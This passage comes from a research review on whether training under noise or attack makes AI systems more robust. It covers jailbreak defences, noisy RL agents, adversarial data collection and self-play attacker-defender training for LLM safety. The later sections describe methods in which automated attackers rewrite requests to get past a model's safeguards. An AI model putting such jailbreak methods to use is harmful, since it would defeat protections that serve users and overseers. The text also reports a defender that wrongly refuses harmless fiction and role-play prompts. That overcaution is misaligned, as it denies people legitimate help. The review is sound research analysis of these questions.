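If narrow training data cause these gaps, training on a wider variety of attacks should help. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained a defender on prompts from an automated attacker that had never seen examples of known jailbreaks. On five families of attack absent from this training, the mean harmfulness of the defender's answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 43.2 percent. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family did not generalize in this way, which suggests that variety caused the improvement.

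The benefit was uneven. Scores on PAIR fell by only 20 to 28 percent, and on one of the two datasets the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50, and it refused more XSTest prompts, mainly those involving fiction or role-play. Many jailbreaks also use fiction or role-play, so a defender that had become more likely to refuse any such prompt would resist those attacks and also wrongly refuse harmless requests.

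Unlike the other studies, *AttentionSwitch* (2026) includes a baseline trained without perturbations. Its defence learns which of a model's attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) to strengthen or weaken. In the baseline run, the harmful training examples were plain requests with no attack applied, and the other settings stayed the same.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts passed | Over-refusal rate |
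|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG only | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| All three | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

Adding both kinds of attack to the plain requests raised the average rejection rate by only 0.14 points. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone raised it by 1.88 points, but the model then let fewer harmless prompts through. Every score was above 96 percent, which left little room for improvement, so harder attacks might reveal larger differences between the four versions. Still, for this defence, most of the protection against unseen attacks came from learning to recognize harmful requests, and perturbing those requests added very little.

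## Whether agents trained under noise beat agents trained without it

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer, an agent acts repeatedly and responds to the results, so a single disturbance can disrupt everything it does afterward. Noise during training also changes the experience the agent learns from, so it can prepare the agent for disturbances or just make the task harder to learn.

### How agents learn, and where noise enters

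In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step, chooses an action and receives a reward. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward.

A simple learner keeps a table with an estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$. After each step, the Q-learning algorithm moves one entry toward what the agent has just experienced:

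$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Language-model agents meet far too many states for a table. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the attempt's advantage is

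$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage. If every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, none has an advantage over the others, so the model learns nothing from that task.

Noise can distort what the agent observes or change the transition function. For a language-model agent, tools can return errors and users can leave out details. Researchers can also disturb the model's internal activations while it acts.

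### Calm training for noisy games

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) asked whether training with or without noise better prepares a simple learner for a noisy environment, much as a tennis player might prepare for wind by practising outdoors or in a calm indoor hall. They rebuilt three Atari games on small grids and made 60 variants (33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout) that differ in layout, in how the ghosts or the opposing paddle move, and in the amount of noise.

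To add noise, they listed every state a game can reach and calculated the probability $p_{ij}$ that an action leads from state $i$ to state $j$. They then added a random number $\delta_{ij}$ and rescaled:

$$T_\delta(s_i,a,s_j) = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j \delta_{ij}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1 at low noise and 0.5 at high noise, and they change before each game. The game can now jump to a state that its rules normally forbid. If negative probabilities count as zero, this happens on about 4 percent of moves at low noise and 17 percent at high noise.

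Some agents trained in the noisy game and others in a version without noise, and all were tested in the noisy game. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the results are averages over 500 agents of each kind. On PacMan's hardest layout, the agents trained without noise earned more reward at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring. They also did better on other PacMan layouts, and matched or beat the noise-trained agents in Pong and Breakout. The effect was not limited to random jumps, since agents trained against ordinary ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones.

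Training without noise did not always produce the better agent. To explain why, Bono and colleagues compared the state-action pairs each agent had tried. The agent trained without noise did as well or better when both agents had explored nearly the same pairs, but the agent trained with noise tended to do better when their exploration differed more, presumably because the other agent had missed situations that matter in the noisy game.

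The evidence for this explanation has a flaw. Bono and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the reward gap. They define the gap as the calm-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's, so a positive correlation would mean that calm training does better when exploration differs more. Their group averages show the opposite, which suggests that a sign is reversed somewhere.

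The learning rule may also contribute. The learning rate was 0.05, so each table entry shifts a little after every unexpected result. If 4 percent of moves ended in a random jump that loses 200 points, the entry would keep fluctuating by about 6 points around its true value. A wasted step in PacMan loses only 1 point, so fluctuations this large can hide which action is better. Training without noise avoids this problem, and the best action is often the same in both versions of the game.

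These results are evidence against even the most modest claim for perturbation training, that it protects against the trained disturbance. But a table stores each state separately, so learning in one state doesn't improve behaviour in another. Noise cannot make such a learner smoother or change which features it relies on, the main ways noise might help a neural network. Bono and colleagues also repeated the PacMan tests with a small neural network, using 50 agents and 10,000 games, and found a similar pattern. They leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning more generally and to real environments.

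### Unreliable users and tools

Noise training has a better chance with language-model agents, because they can apply what they learn on one task to others. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this with NoisyAgent, a method for training agents that handle customer service, deliveries and travel bookings. A separate language model creates the noise by making simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and by making tools fail, cut off their output, give misleading information or add irrelevant details. The user's underlying goal stays the same.

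Training starts without noise. Later, up to half of the attempts at each task are noisy, and the method calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. If 80 percent of clean attempts succeeded but only 20 percent of noisy ones did, one shared average would give every success an advantage of 1. Separate averages would give a noisy success an advantage of 2 and a clean success only 0.5, so the agent would learn more from succeeding despite the noise.

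The amount of noise depends on the gap between the two success rates:

$$\Delta = \text{success rate without noise} - \text{success rate with noise}$$

When $\Delta$, the gap between the success rates on clean and noisy attempts, falls below 0.05, the method makes the noise more severe and adds it to more attempts. An agent that succeeds on 60 percent of clean attempts and 52 percent of noisy ones keeps training at the same noise level. If its noisy rate rises above 55 percent while its clean rate stays at 60, the method increases the noise.

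The baseline closest to NoisyAgent trains with the same algorithm, GSPO, and the same loss settings, but only on clean attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, first for the baseline and then for NoisyAgent.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B, noisy test | Qwen3-8B, standard test | Qwen3-32B, noisy test | Qwen3-32B, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8 → 36.4 | 46.5 → 47.6 | 37.7 → 43.2 | 58.6 → 60.3 |
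| Airline | 32.5 → 38.0 | 37.5 → 40.0 | 39.0 → 46.0 | 46.5 → 49.5 |
| Telecom | 34.4 → 38.4 | 39.0 → 40.8 | 39.3 → 43.4 | 43.9 → 45.4 |
| Delivery | 16.0 → 21.5 | 21.3 → 22.3 | 23.8 → 28.8 | 27.3 → 29.0 |
| In-store | 15.0 → 16.3 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 17.5 → 22.0 | 30.5 → 32.3 |
| Travel | 2.8 → 4.8 | 4.5 → 5.0 | 7.5 → 9.5 | 9.0 → 9.8 |

NoisyAgent did better in every comparison. The average gain on noisy tests was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one.

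However, the noise in the test closely resembles the noise in training. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark used for the test, adds noise to existing agent benchmarks, and almost all of the 24 models it evaluated lost accuracy. Its tool noise consists of failures, incomplete responses, wrong or misleading information and redundant details, all of which are also in NoisyAgent's training. Its users can be ambiguous, inconsistent or redundant, as in NoisyAgent's training, but they can also drift off topic or probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. Only topic drift is clearly new, because one list of NoisyAgent's training noise includes out-of-scope requests, which may also probe those limits.

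The wording of the noise does differ between training and test. Wang, Chen and colleagues searched for a prompt that made the noise as harmful as possible to another model, o3, while keeping the tasks solvable. But the two research teams overlap, and the agents trained on tasks from the same domains as the test. The results on noisy tasks therefore show protection against familiar kinds of noise, newly worded. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, left runtime failures out of training, so their gain on those failures was evidence of transfer.

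Scores on standard tests suggest that training under noise helps, with average gains of 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger, or 28 and 38 more successes in 2,312 attempts. Scores improved in all six domains, but these results are not independent because they come from the same trained model, and repeating the test four times does not measure how much results vary between training runs. NoisyAgent's replies were also about twice as long as the baseline's in the retail domain, even without noise, so the agents differ in more than their ability to handle noise.

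Extra difficulty could explain some of the gain on clean tasks. Suppose an agent attempts each task in a group of 16. If it succeeds 95 percent of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 44 percent of groups, and the agent learns nothing from those groups. If noise lowers its success rate to 75 percent, all 16 succeed in only 1 percent of groups. Harder tasks without noise would have the same effect. Chen and colleagues describe noise as "implicit difficulty augmentation", but they did not train a baseline on harder clean tasks. In three of the domains, they had already selected tasks with medium to low success rates, so extra difficulty could explain less of the gain there.

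### Users whose words go missing

A later study of similar agents, *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no such benefit. The researchers gave each sentence in a simulated user's reply a 0, 20 or 40 percent chance of being replaced by the word "inaudible", and did not tell the simulated user which sentences were masked. They trained two small models at each masking rate and tested each trained model at all three rates.

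The table gives success rates in percent on two benchmarks. One is the retail part of $\tau^2$-bench, which is also the source of NoisyAgent's retail tasks. The other, ToolWOZ, covers bookings for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions.

| Model and benchmark | Masking in test | Trained without masking | Trained with 20% masking | Trained with 40% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, $\tau^2$-bench | none | 53.9 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
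| Qwen3.5-4B, $\tau^2$-bench | 40% | 41.2 | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ToolWOZ | none | 85.5 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ToolWOZ | 40% | 74.6 | 77.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, $\tau^2$-bench | none | 40.2 | 34.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, $\tau^2$-bench | 40% | 33.3 | 26.5 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ToolWOZ | none | 74.9 | 76.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ToolWOZ | 40% | 63.7 | 66.8 | 62.1 |

Masked training sometimes came out ahead, but never by more than chance could explain, since three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points. For the larger model on $\tau^2$-bench, Bao and colleagues compared masked and unmasked training at several stages of training and at all three test rates. Masked training did worse in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average. It did not protect that model even against the disturbance used in training, and it lowered the clean score.

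Identical runs varied by 6.1 points, which is more than any of NoisyAgent's clean gains. That variation was measured on smaller models and a different benchmark, so it does not overturn those gains, but it shows why repeated training runs matter.

### Recovering from faulty reasoning

A model that reasons step by step can also go wrong without any outside disturbance. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from such errors. They first collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They then gave a stronger model a problem and the opening of a wrong solution, as if it had written that opening itself. The model continued from there and earned a reward only if its final answer was correct. Training did not reward or penalize the supplied opening.

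A controller adjusts how much of the wrong solution the model sees. For each problem, the share $\rho$ changes after every round according to the model's accuracy $a$:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75)$$

with $\rho$ kept between 0 and 0.5. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, the model sees about 4 percentage points more of the wrong solution next time. If only 8 succeed, it sees 5 points less.

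The tests contain no borrowed errors, so they measure clean accuracy. MATH500, AMC23 and the two AIME tests contain mathematics problems, and BBEH covers other kinds of reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | BBEH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 83.6 | 63.1 | 22.1 | 18.1 | 11.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, correct openings | 80.2 | 58.9 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 36.6 |
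| Qwen3-4B, DenoiseRL | 85.6 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 10.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 87.8 | 69.7 | 24.0 | 22.9 | 10.6 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct openings | 85.6 | 63.6 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, DenoiseRL | 88.0 | 71.4 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 44.9 |

DenoiseRL raised the average by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. With another learning algorithm, DAPO, the gains were 2.5 and 2.4 points. Training with correct openings lowered the average, so starting from someone else's text does not explain the improvement. But correct openings make problems easier, so this comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from learning to recover or from practising on harder problems.

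The most disruptive errors did not produce the largest gain. The smaller model averaged 40.5 percent with random text as the opening, 40.7 with wrong solutions from its own untrained version, and 42.2 with wrong solutions from the weak model. At a fixed length, the model's own errors were initially the most disruptive, and they lowered accuracy by 14.9 points on average over training, compared with 6.9 for the weak model's errors. However, the weak model's errors stayed disruptive for longer, so difficulty late in training may still have mattered.

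Xu and colleagues also tested the method on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, using a weak agent's actions as the borrowed openings. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised the success rate from 80.7 to 96.3 percent in familiar settings and from 79.9 to 88.1 percent in unfamiliar ones. The improvement in unfamiliar settings formally counts as a transfer gain. But ordinarily trained agents scored almost the same in both settings, so the shift was mild, and most of the improvement probably reflects better play in general.

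These are the clearest gains on clean tests among the agent studies, but they do not refute the narrow view of perturbation training. Models make their own mistakes even when nobody adds noise, so practice at recovering from mistakes resembles an ordinary test. The gains also came with more computation. DenoiseRL's responses were 1.89 times as long as those from ordinary training, and each training step took 1.37 times as long.

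### Noise inside the model

To cut the cost of running a language model, engineers often prune it (remove some of its parts) or quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits). Both can make an agent perform much worse. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with SPrPO, which disturbs the model's activations during reinforcement learning by multiplying the signal in each internal channel $c$ by $1+\xi_c$, where $\xi_c$ is Gaussian noise.

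A theorem explains why the noise needs careful control. The same training update may help the agent under one perturbation and harm it under another. If the expected improvement is at least $m$ and its variance across perturbations is at most $v$, the update does no harm under at least a share $1-\beta$ of perturbations whenever

$$m \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,v}$$

To cover 90 percent of perturbations, $m$ must be at least three times the standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$. SPrPO adds less noise to sensitive channels to keep this variation small. A channel whose noise affects the training objective four times as strongly as another's gets a quarter as much noise. The total amount of noise also depends on a rough estimate of how much the model can still improve.

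The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. Uniform noise has the same strength in every channel.

| Test condition | WebShop, no noise in training | WebShop, uniform noise | WebShop, SPrPO | ALFWorld, no noise in training | ALFWorld, uniform noise | ALFWorld, SPrPO |
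|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 57.0 | 50.6 | 60.0 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 91.9 |
| Gaussian noise in channels | 18.7 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 65.0 | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| 20% of channels removed | 2.3 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 41.7 | 23.7 | 47.1 |
| Single weights removed (40% in WebShop, 70% in ALFWorld) | 42.0 | 34.3 | 50.2 | 41.1 | 32.9 | 58.0 |
| 6-bit weights | 45.2 | 39.8 | 55.7 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 91.2 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 47.8 | 39.2 | 48.1 |

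The gain under Gaussian noise shows protection against the kind of noise used in training. Removing or rounding individual weights differs from adding Gaussian noise, so gains under those changes are evidence of transfer. In ALFWorld, SPrPO's advantage was 4.3 points in the unaltered model and 16.9 points after weight removal. With 6-bit weights it was again 4.3 points, so better performance before rounding could account for all of it. In WebShop, the advantage was 3.0 points in the unaltered model and 10.5 points with 6-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, there was no clear gain on either benchmark.

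The clean gain is convincing in ALFWorld, where results varied by less than a point between seeds, but uncertain in WebShop, where the results of ordinary training varied by more than 4 points. Wang, Li and colleagues also report WebShop results for five other SPrPO settings, only one of which beat ordinary training on the unaltered model, by 0.4 points. Picking the best of several noise settings can exaggerate a gain, as it did with language models trained on shuffled instructions. SPrPO also took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long per training step.

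### How much noise, and when

Within each method, the amount and timing of noise made a large difference. Chen and colleagues trained several versions of their 8B agent for the delivery tasks. On standard tests, the untrained model succeeded 13.8 percent of the time, and training without noise raised this to 21.3 percent. Training with noise in every attempt raised it only to 14.8 percent. Mixing clean and noisy attempts at a constant level of noise brought it to 21.5 percent, and increasing the noise gradually brought it to 22.3. On noisy tests, the agent scored 16.0 percent after clean training, 20.0 with the constant mixture and 21.5 with the gradual schedule, so most of the improvement over clean training came from the mixture.

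Noise harms training on difficult tasks through the same arithmetic that makes it useful on easy ones. If noise lowers an agent's success rate from 20 to 5 percent, the share of 16-attempt groups in which every attempt fails rises from 3 to 44 percent. An agent that rarely succeeds even without noise may then have almost nothing to learn from.

DenoiseRL's controller avoids this by adjusting the share of the wrong solution separately for each problem. Compared with ordinary GRPO, a fixed share raised the smaller model's average by about 0.5 points, adjusting one share for all problems raised it by 0.9, and adjusting the share for each problem raised it by 2.6. The choice of channels also mattered in SPrPO. Without the reduction for sensitive channels, the unaltered WebShop agent scored 48.8 percent, compared with 57.0 percent from training without noise.

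Varying the masking rate during training is not enough if the agent cannot work out what the masking has hidden. Bao and colleagues tried mixing masking rates and raising the rate gradually from 0 to 40 percent, and neither helped by more than chance would explain. The smaller model lost 9 to 11 points on unmasked ToolWOZ users. After a masked reply, an agent can ask the user to repeat the missing detail. A prompt that made agents do this five times as often barely changed their success, because they often failed to recognize what was missing. They listed as missing about half of the details they had already received.

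In the other language-model studies, the agent could see more clearly that something had gone wrong, or could correct it directly by calling a failed tool again or rechecking a line of reasoning. In the noisy Atari games, no action could prevent a random jump, so the agent had less to gain from experiencing one.

*CLEANER* (2026) takes the opposite approach and cleans up an agent's own attempts before training on them. Switching the method on partway through a run made training more stable and reduced the agent's faulty tool calls. Errors in training data can therefore help or hurt an agent, depending on whether training teaches it to correct them.

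Bao and colleagues' remedy was to improve how training assigns credit. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a well-timed question gets no more credit than a repeated failed search. Their method, STAGPO, has the agent write down what it needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. STAGPO then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. With 40 percent masking in both training and testing, this raised the smaller model's success on ToolWOZ from 72.0 to 76.8 percent. Both of those agents trained under noise, so the gain came from the learning method. STAGPO agents trained without masking also did at least as well with masked users as GRPO agents trained with it.

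## Whether repeated exposure makes later disturbances easier to handle

The agent studies mostly compared agents after training had ended, whereas the antifragility claim concerns a series of disturbances. Its advocates say that after several rounds of disturbance and learning, a system should handle an unfamiliar disturbance better than an otherwise identical system that had the same amount of training without disturbances.

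### A traffic controller under growing disruption

In *Antifragile perimeter control*, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to limit the traffic entering a simulated city centre. As cars enter a district, the number of trips completed per minute rises until the district holds a critical number of cars. Beyond that point, congestion slows everyone down and eventually gridlocks the district. Every three minutes, the agent sets the traffic lights on the centre's boundary to let through between 10 and 90 percent of the waiting traffic.

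The team started from an existing agent, whose inputs are the number of cars on each type of route and an estimate of demand. They replaced the demand estimate with how fast the number of cars is changing, the change in that rate, and the number of trips completed. They also changed the reward to build in spare capacity. The agent gets a bonus for moving toward the critical number of cars, but the bonus shrinks near that number and becomes a penalty beyond it. The reward also penalizes a fast approach more than a slow one. The agent therefore tends to stop a little short of the critical number, which leaves room for a surge.

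Each agent trained on 50 simulated peak periods with normal traffic and then on 25 with steadily growing disruption. In one version, the disruption was up to 12,000 extra cars inside the centre, about a third of normal demand. In another, the centre's road capacity shrank by up to 30 percent, as it might during roadworks or bad weather. The researchers measured performance at each level of disruption before the agent trained on it. They compared the new agent with the existing one and with conventional controllers that plan ahead using a mathematical model of the traffic.

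The new agent's advantage grew with the disruption. Over the 25 periods of extra demand, cars spent 10.7 percent less time on the roads under the new agent than under the existing one, and in the last period 27.6 percent less. With shrinking capacity, the figures were 18.5 and 41.9 percent. The new design clearly copes better with heavy disruption, but both agents went through the same disruptions, so the comparison cannot show that disruption improved either of them. That would require comparing the new agent with a copy that trains on 25 more periods of normal traffic before facing the worst disruption, which the study did not do.

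The widening gap could come from better inputs rather than repeated exposure. The existing agent followed its demand estimate closely, so it reopened the boundary as demand fell, even though the centre was still too full. A conventional controller that estimated the lost capacity as it went along cut total time by 31.6 percent at the worst disruption, although it learned nothing from earlier periods. The spare capacity contributed little, since removing the reward for it raised total time by only 3 percent under the greatest loss of capacity.

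One result hints that learning during the disruptions mattered. When Sun and colleagues cut the learning rates to a quarter, total time at the highest demand more than doubled. However, the slower-learning agent may also have been less well trained when the disruptions began.

The test disruptions differed from those in training only in size. When demand grew, each period's surge was about 480 cars larger than the last, so the agent had just trained on almost the same conditions. The same limit applied to a version with random variation and a case study with traffic data from Zurich. No agent trained on surges in demand and then faced a loss of capacity, which would have tested transfer to a different kind of disruption.

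The team calls its controller only relatively antifragile and says that fully antifragile traffic control may be unattainable. It measures antifragility by the skewness of total time over the 25 disrupted periods, which is positive when delays accelerate as disruption grows. Under extra demand, skewness was 0.43 for the new agent and 0.84 for the existing one, so delays accelerated for both. Even a negative value would not establish a benefit. For example, total times of 10, 30, 40, 45 and 48 have negative skewness, although each is worse than the last. Skewness can also level off because the system has failed completely, as it did with the existing agent once its network gridlocked.

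### Stress as a signal for later learning

*When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) makes a weaker claim. It presents CAFE, a method to look for patterns in how teams of language-model agents respond to stress. A later learning process might be able to use these patterns.

They tested five designs on questions about risk at banks:

- a single agent
- four specialists and a coordinator
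- a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, settled by an arbitrator
- a debate with a controller that can demand a stricter answer
- three independent analysts whose answers another agent merges

Each design received 50 clean prompts and ten stressed versions of each. The 500 stressed prompts contained contradictory claims, excess detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures, each at a random intensity between 0 and 1. An automated judge scored every answer on coherence, well-grounded new inferences, handling of contradictions and preservation of structure.

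CAFE then works backward from the scores to the stress:

1. Fit a curve that predicts each score from the four intensities.
2. For each answer, find the intensities that best explain its scores, with a penalty for moving far from the intensities in the prompt. The result is the "effective stress".
3. Add up the variances of the four effective intensities and subtract the same sum for the designed ones.

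If $x$ is the designed stress and $\hat{x}$ the effective stress, the result is

$$\mathcal{G} = \big(\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\hat{x}\|^2\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}x\|^2\big)$$

Each bracket is the difference between the two sides of Jensen's inequality for the squared length, so it is called the "Jensen gap". De la Chica and colleagues call a system "antifragility-compatible" if its gap exceeds 0.01. The last column of the table gives the typical error of the fitted curves.

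| Design | Quality, clean | Quality, stressed | Fall | Jensen gap | Error of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysts | 0.840 | 0.543 | 35.4% | 0.098 | 0.129 |
| Specialists | 0.814 | 0.547 | 32.8% | 0.087 | 0.116 |
| Debate with controller | 0.821 | 0.553 | 32.6% | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Single agent | 0.831 | 0.566 | 31.8% | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Debate | 0.834 | 0.553 | 33.7% | 0.078 | 0.113 |

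Quality fell by about a third in every design, so the researchers do not claim that stress improved the answers. The experiment could not have shown improvement with exposure, because nothing in it carried lessons from one stressed prompt to the next. Every gap was positive, but the researchers argue only that a positive gap reveals structured variation, which a memory or a mechanism for choosing between designs might later use.

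The measure does not support even that, because random scatter in the scores is enough to produce a positive gap. Take a single stress $x$ and a score $s = a - bx + e$, where $e$ is scatter unrelated to the stress. Suppose the fitted curve is exactly right. The effective stress is the value of $\hat{x}$ that minimizes

$$(s - a + b\hat{x})^2 + \lambda(\hat{x}-x)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty in step 2. The solution and its variance are

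$$\hat{x} = x - \frac{b\,e}{b^2+\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{x}) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \left(\frac{b}{b^2+\lambda}\right)^2\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

The gap is the last term, which is positive whenever there is scatter. With the paper's $\lambda$ of 0.05, a slope $b$ of 0.5 and scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap is 0.028, nearly three times the threshold. Four kinds of stress can each contribute. If a system's scores followed the curve exactly, its gap would be zero, although its response would be the most predictable and presumably the easiest to learn from.

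The published figures fit this explanation. On average, designed stress explained less than half of the variation in scores. The three designs with the largest errors of fit also had the three largest gaps, in the same order, though five designs are too few to be conclusive. The confidence intervals all lie above zero, but the team calculated them by resampling the same answers, which reproduces their scatter.

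The paper formally defines the gap with a smooth map from designed to effective stress, which would average out much of the scatter, but the calculation it describes uses the individual reconstructed values. A simple check would be to generate scores from the fitted curves plus random noise and see whether the gap is just as large.

### Rounds of human attack

In repeated stress testing, people or models search for a system's failures, developers train the system on them, and the search begins again. An early large example is *Adversarial NLI*, or ANLI, the harder of the two benchmarks that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write sentences that would make a model misjudge whether they followed from a passage. Other people checked the answers, and the team trained a new model after each of three rounds.

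Later rounds were harder for the writers. The share of their sentences that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3 percent in the first round to 8.1 in the second and 8.6 in the third. But the team replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round, which could explain most of that fall. The second and third rounds both used RoBERTa. On Wikipedia passages, the only source common to both rounds, the rate fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percent, and the average number of attempts rose from 6.4 to 7.4.

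The tests also got harder, so a model's scores in different rounds are not directly comparable. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that examples are harder when they are built against stronger models. Tracking one model's score on a fixed round as its training data grows is more informative. The table does this for BERT, which writers tried to fool only in the first round. Guessing would score about 33 percent.

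| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| + all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

Training on the first two rounds raised BERT's score on the third by 4.6 points, but only to the level of guessing. Training on the third round itself added 12.7 points. Part of this difference may come from the extra examples, since the third round had more than the first two combined.

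Results on data from outside the loop were mixed. Adding all three rounds to RoBERTa's training raised its score on a numerical reasoning test from 62.1 to 80.6 percent and its score on antonyms by 4 to 5 points. Its scores on tests of negation, misleading word overlap, sentence length and spelling errors changed by 0.6 points or less. The largest gain was in a skill that the attacks had often tested, since writers had relied on numbers in more than 30 percent of the examples that Nie and colleagues analysed from each of the first two rounds.

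A randomized experiment produced less favourable results. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool a model or to write questions with no model involved, then trained models on equal numbers of each. Training on the adversarial questions usually improved scores on other adversarial tests, by 6 to 9 points in one comparison, but typically lowered scores on 12 outside datasets.

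That experiment had only one round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on Dynabench, a platform for repeated testing of this kind. In each round, three groups of writers each produced 550 sentences about the same ten passages. One group tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third wrote without a model.

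Only the retrained model became harder to fool over the rounds. The team then trained models on each group's data and tested them on about 1,000 new sentences about the same passages, most of which the team wrote without using a model. Through the first four rounds, models trained on the data written without a model did best. After 20 rounds, those trained on data from the retrained loop did best, making 26 percent fewer errors than those trained on the data written without a model. The examples from the retrained loop were longer and more varied than the others, but each cost about twice as much.

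This is close to the comparison needed to test the claim, since all three models started from the same point and their writers produced equal numbers of sentences. The benefit also took many rounds to appear, but it did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside datasets, Wallace and colleagues found that all three models were about as accurate as the starting model, which had not trained on any of the new data.

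### Rounds of automated attack

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model alternate between an attacker, which rewrites requests to get past the model's safeguards, and a defender, which responds to them. They give a theoretical reason to expect broad protection. The defender scores 0 for a plain refusal and less than 0 for an unsafe answer. If the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, no prompt can produce an unsafe answer. If one did, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. Actual training may never reach such an equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only what the automated judge counts as unsafe.

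The main comparison group trained on a fixed set of attacks. When both groups also practised ordinary conversation, their training took about the same time on one model with reported timings. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 37.2 percent of the time after self-play and 50.5 percent after training on fixed attacks. WildJailbreak also supplied the starting requests for self-play. On HarmBench, an outside benchmark, the figures were 6.4 and 8.4 percent, and on a set of human-written "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks they were 10.6 and 10.4 percent. The self-play model complied with slightly fewer harmless requests. Changing attacks therefore had a modest advantage over fixed ones, but both groups trained on attacks, so neither serves as a control trained without them.

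The attacker succeeded less often as self-play went on, but this drop does not measure the defender's progress, because the attacker was changing too. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which also trains an attacker in a loop, the attacker's success rate against a fixed model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 21.8 to 67.8 percent over 16 iterations. If a defender improved just as fast, the success rate inside the loop would stay flat even though both had improved.

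The defences can also change between rounds. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an ongoing competition in which people attack a guarded agent for four days, and developers then spend three days retraining the guard on the successful attacks. The first version had one guard, which screened prompts. Attackers now also have to get past a second guard that screens responses. This addition might reduce the number of successful attacks even if retraining had improved neither guard.

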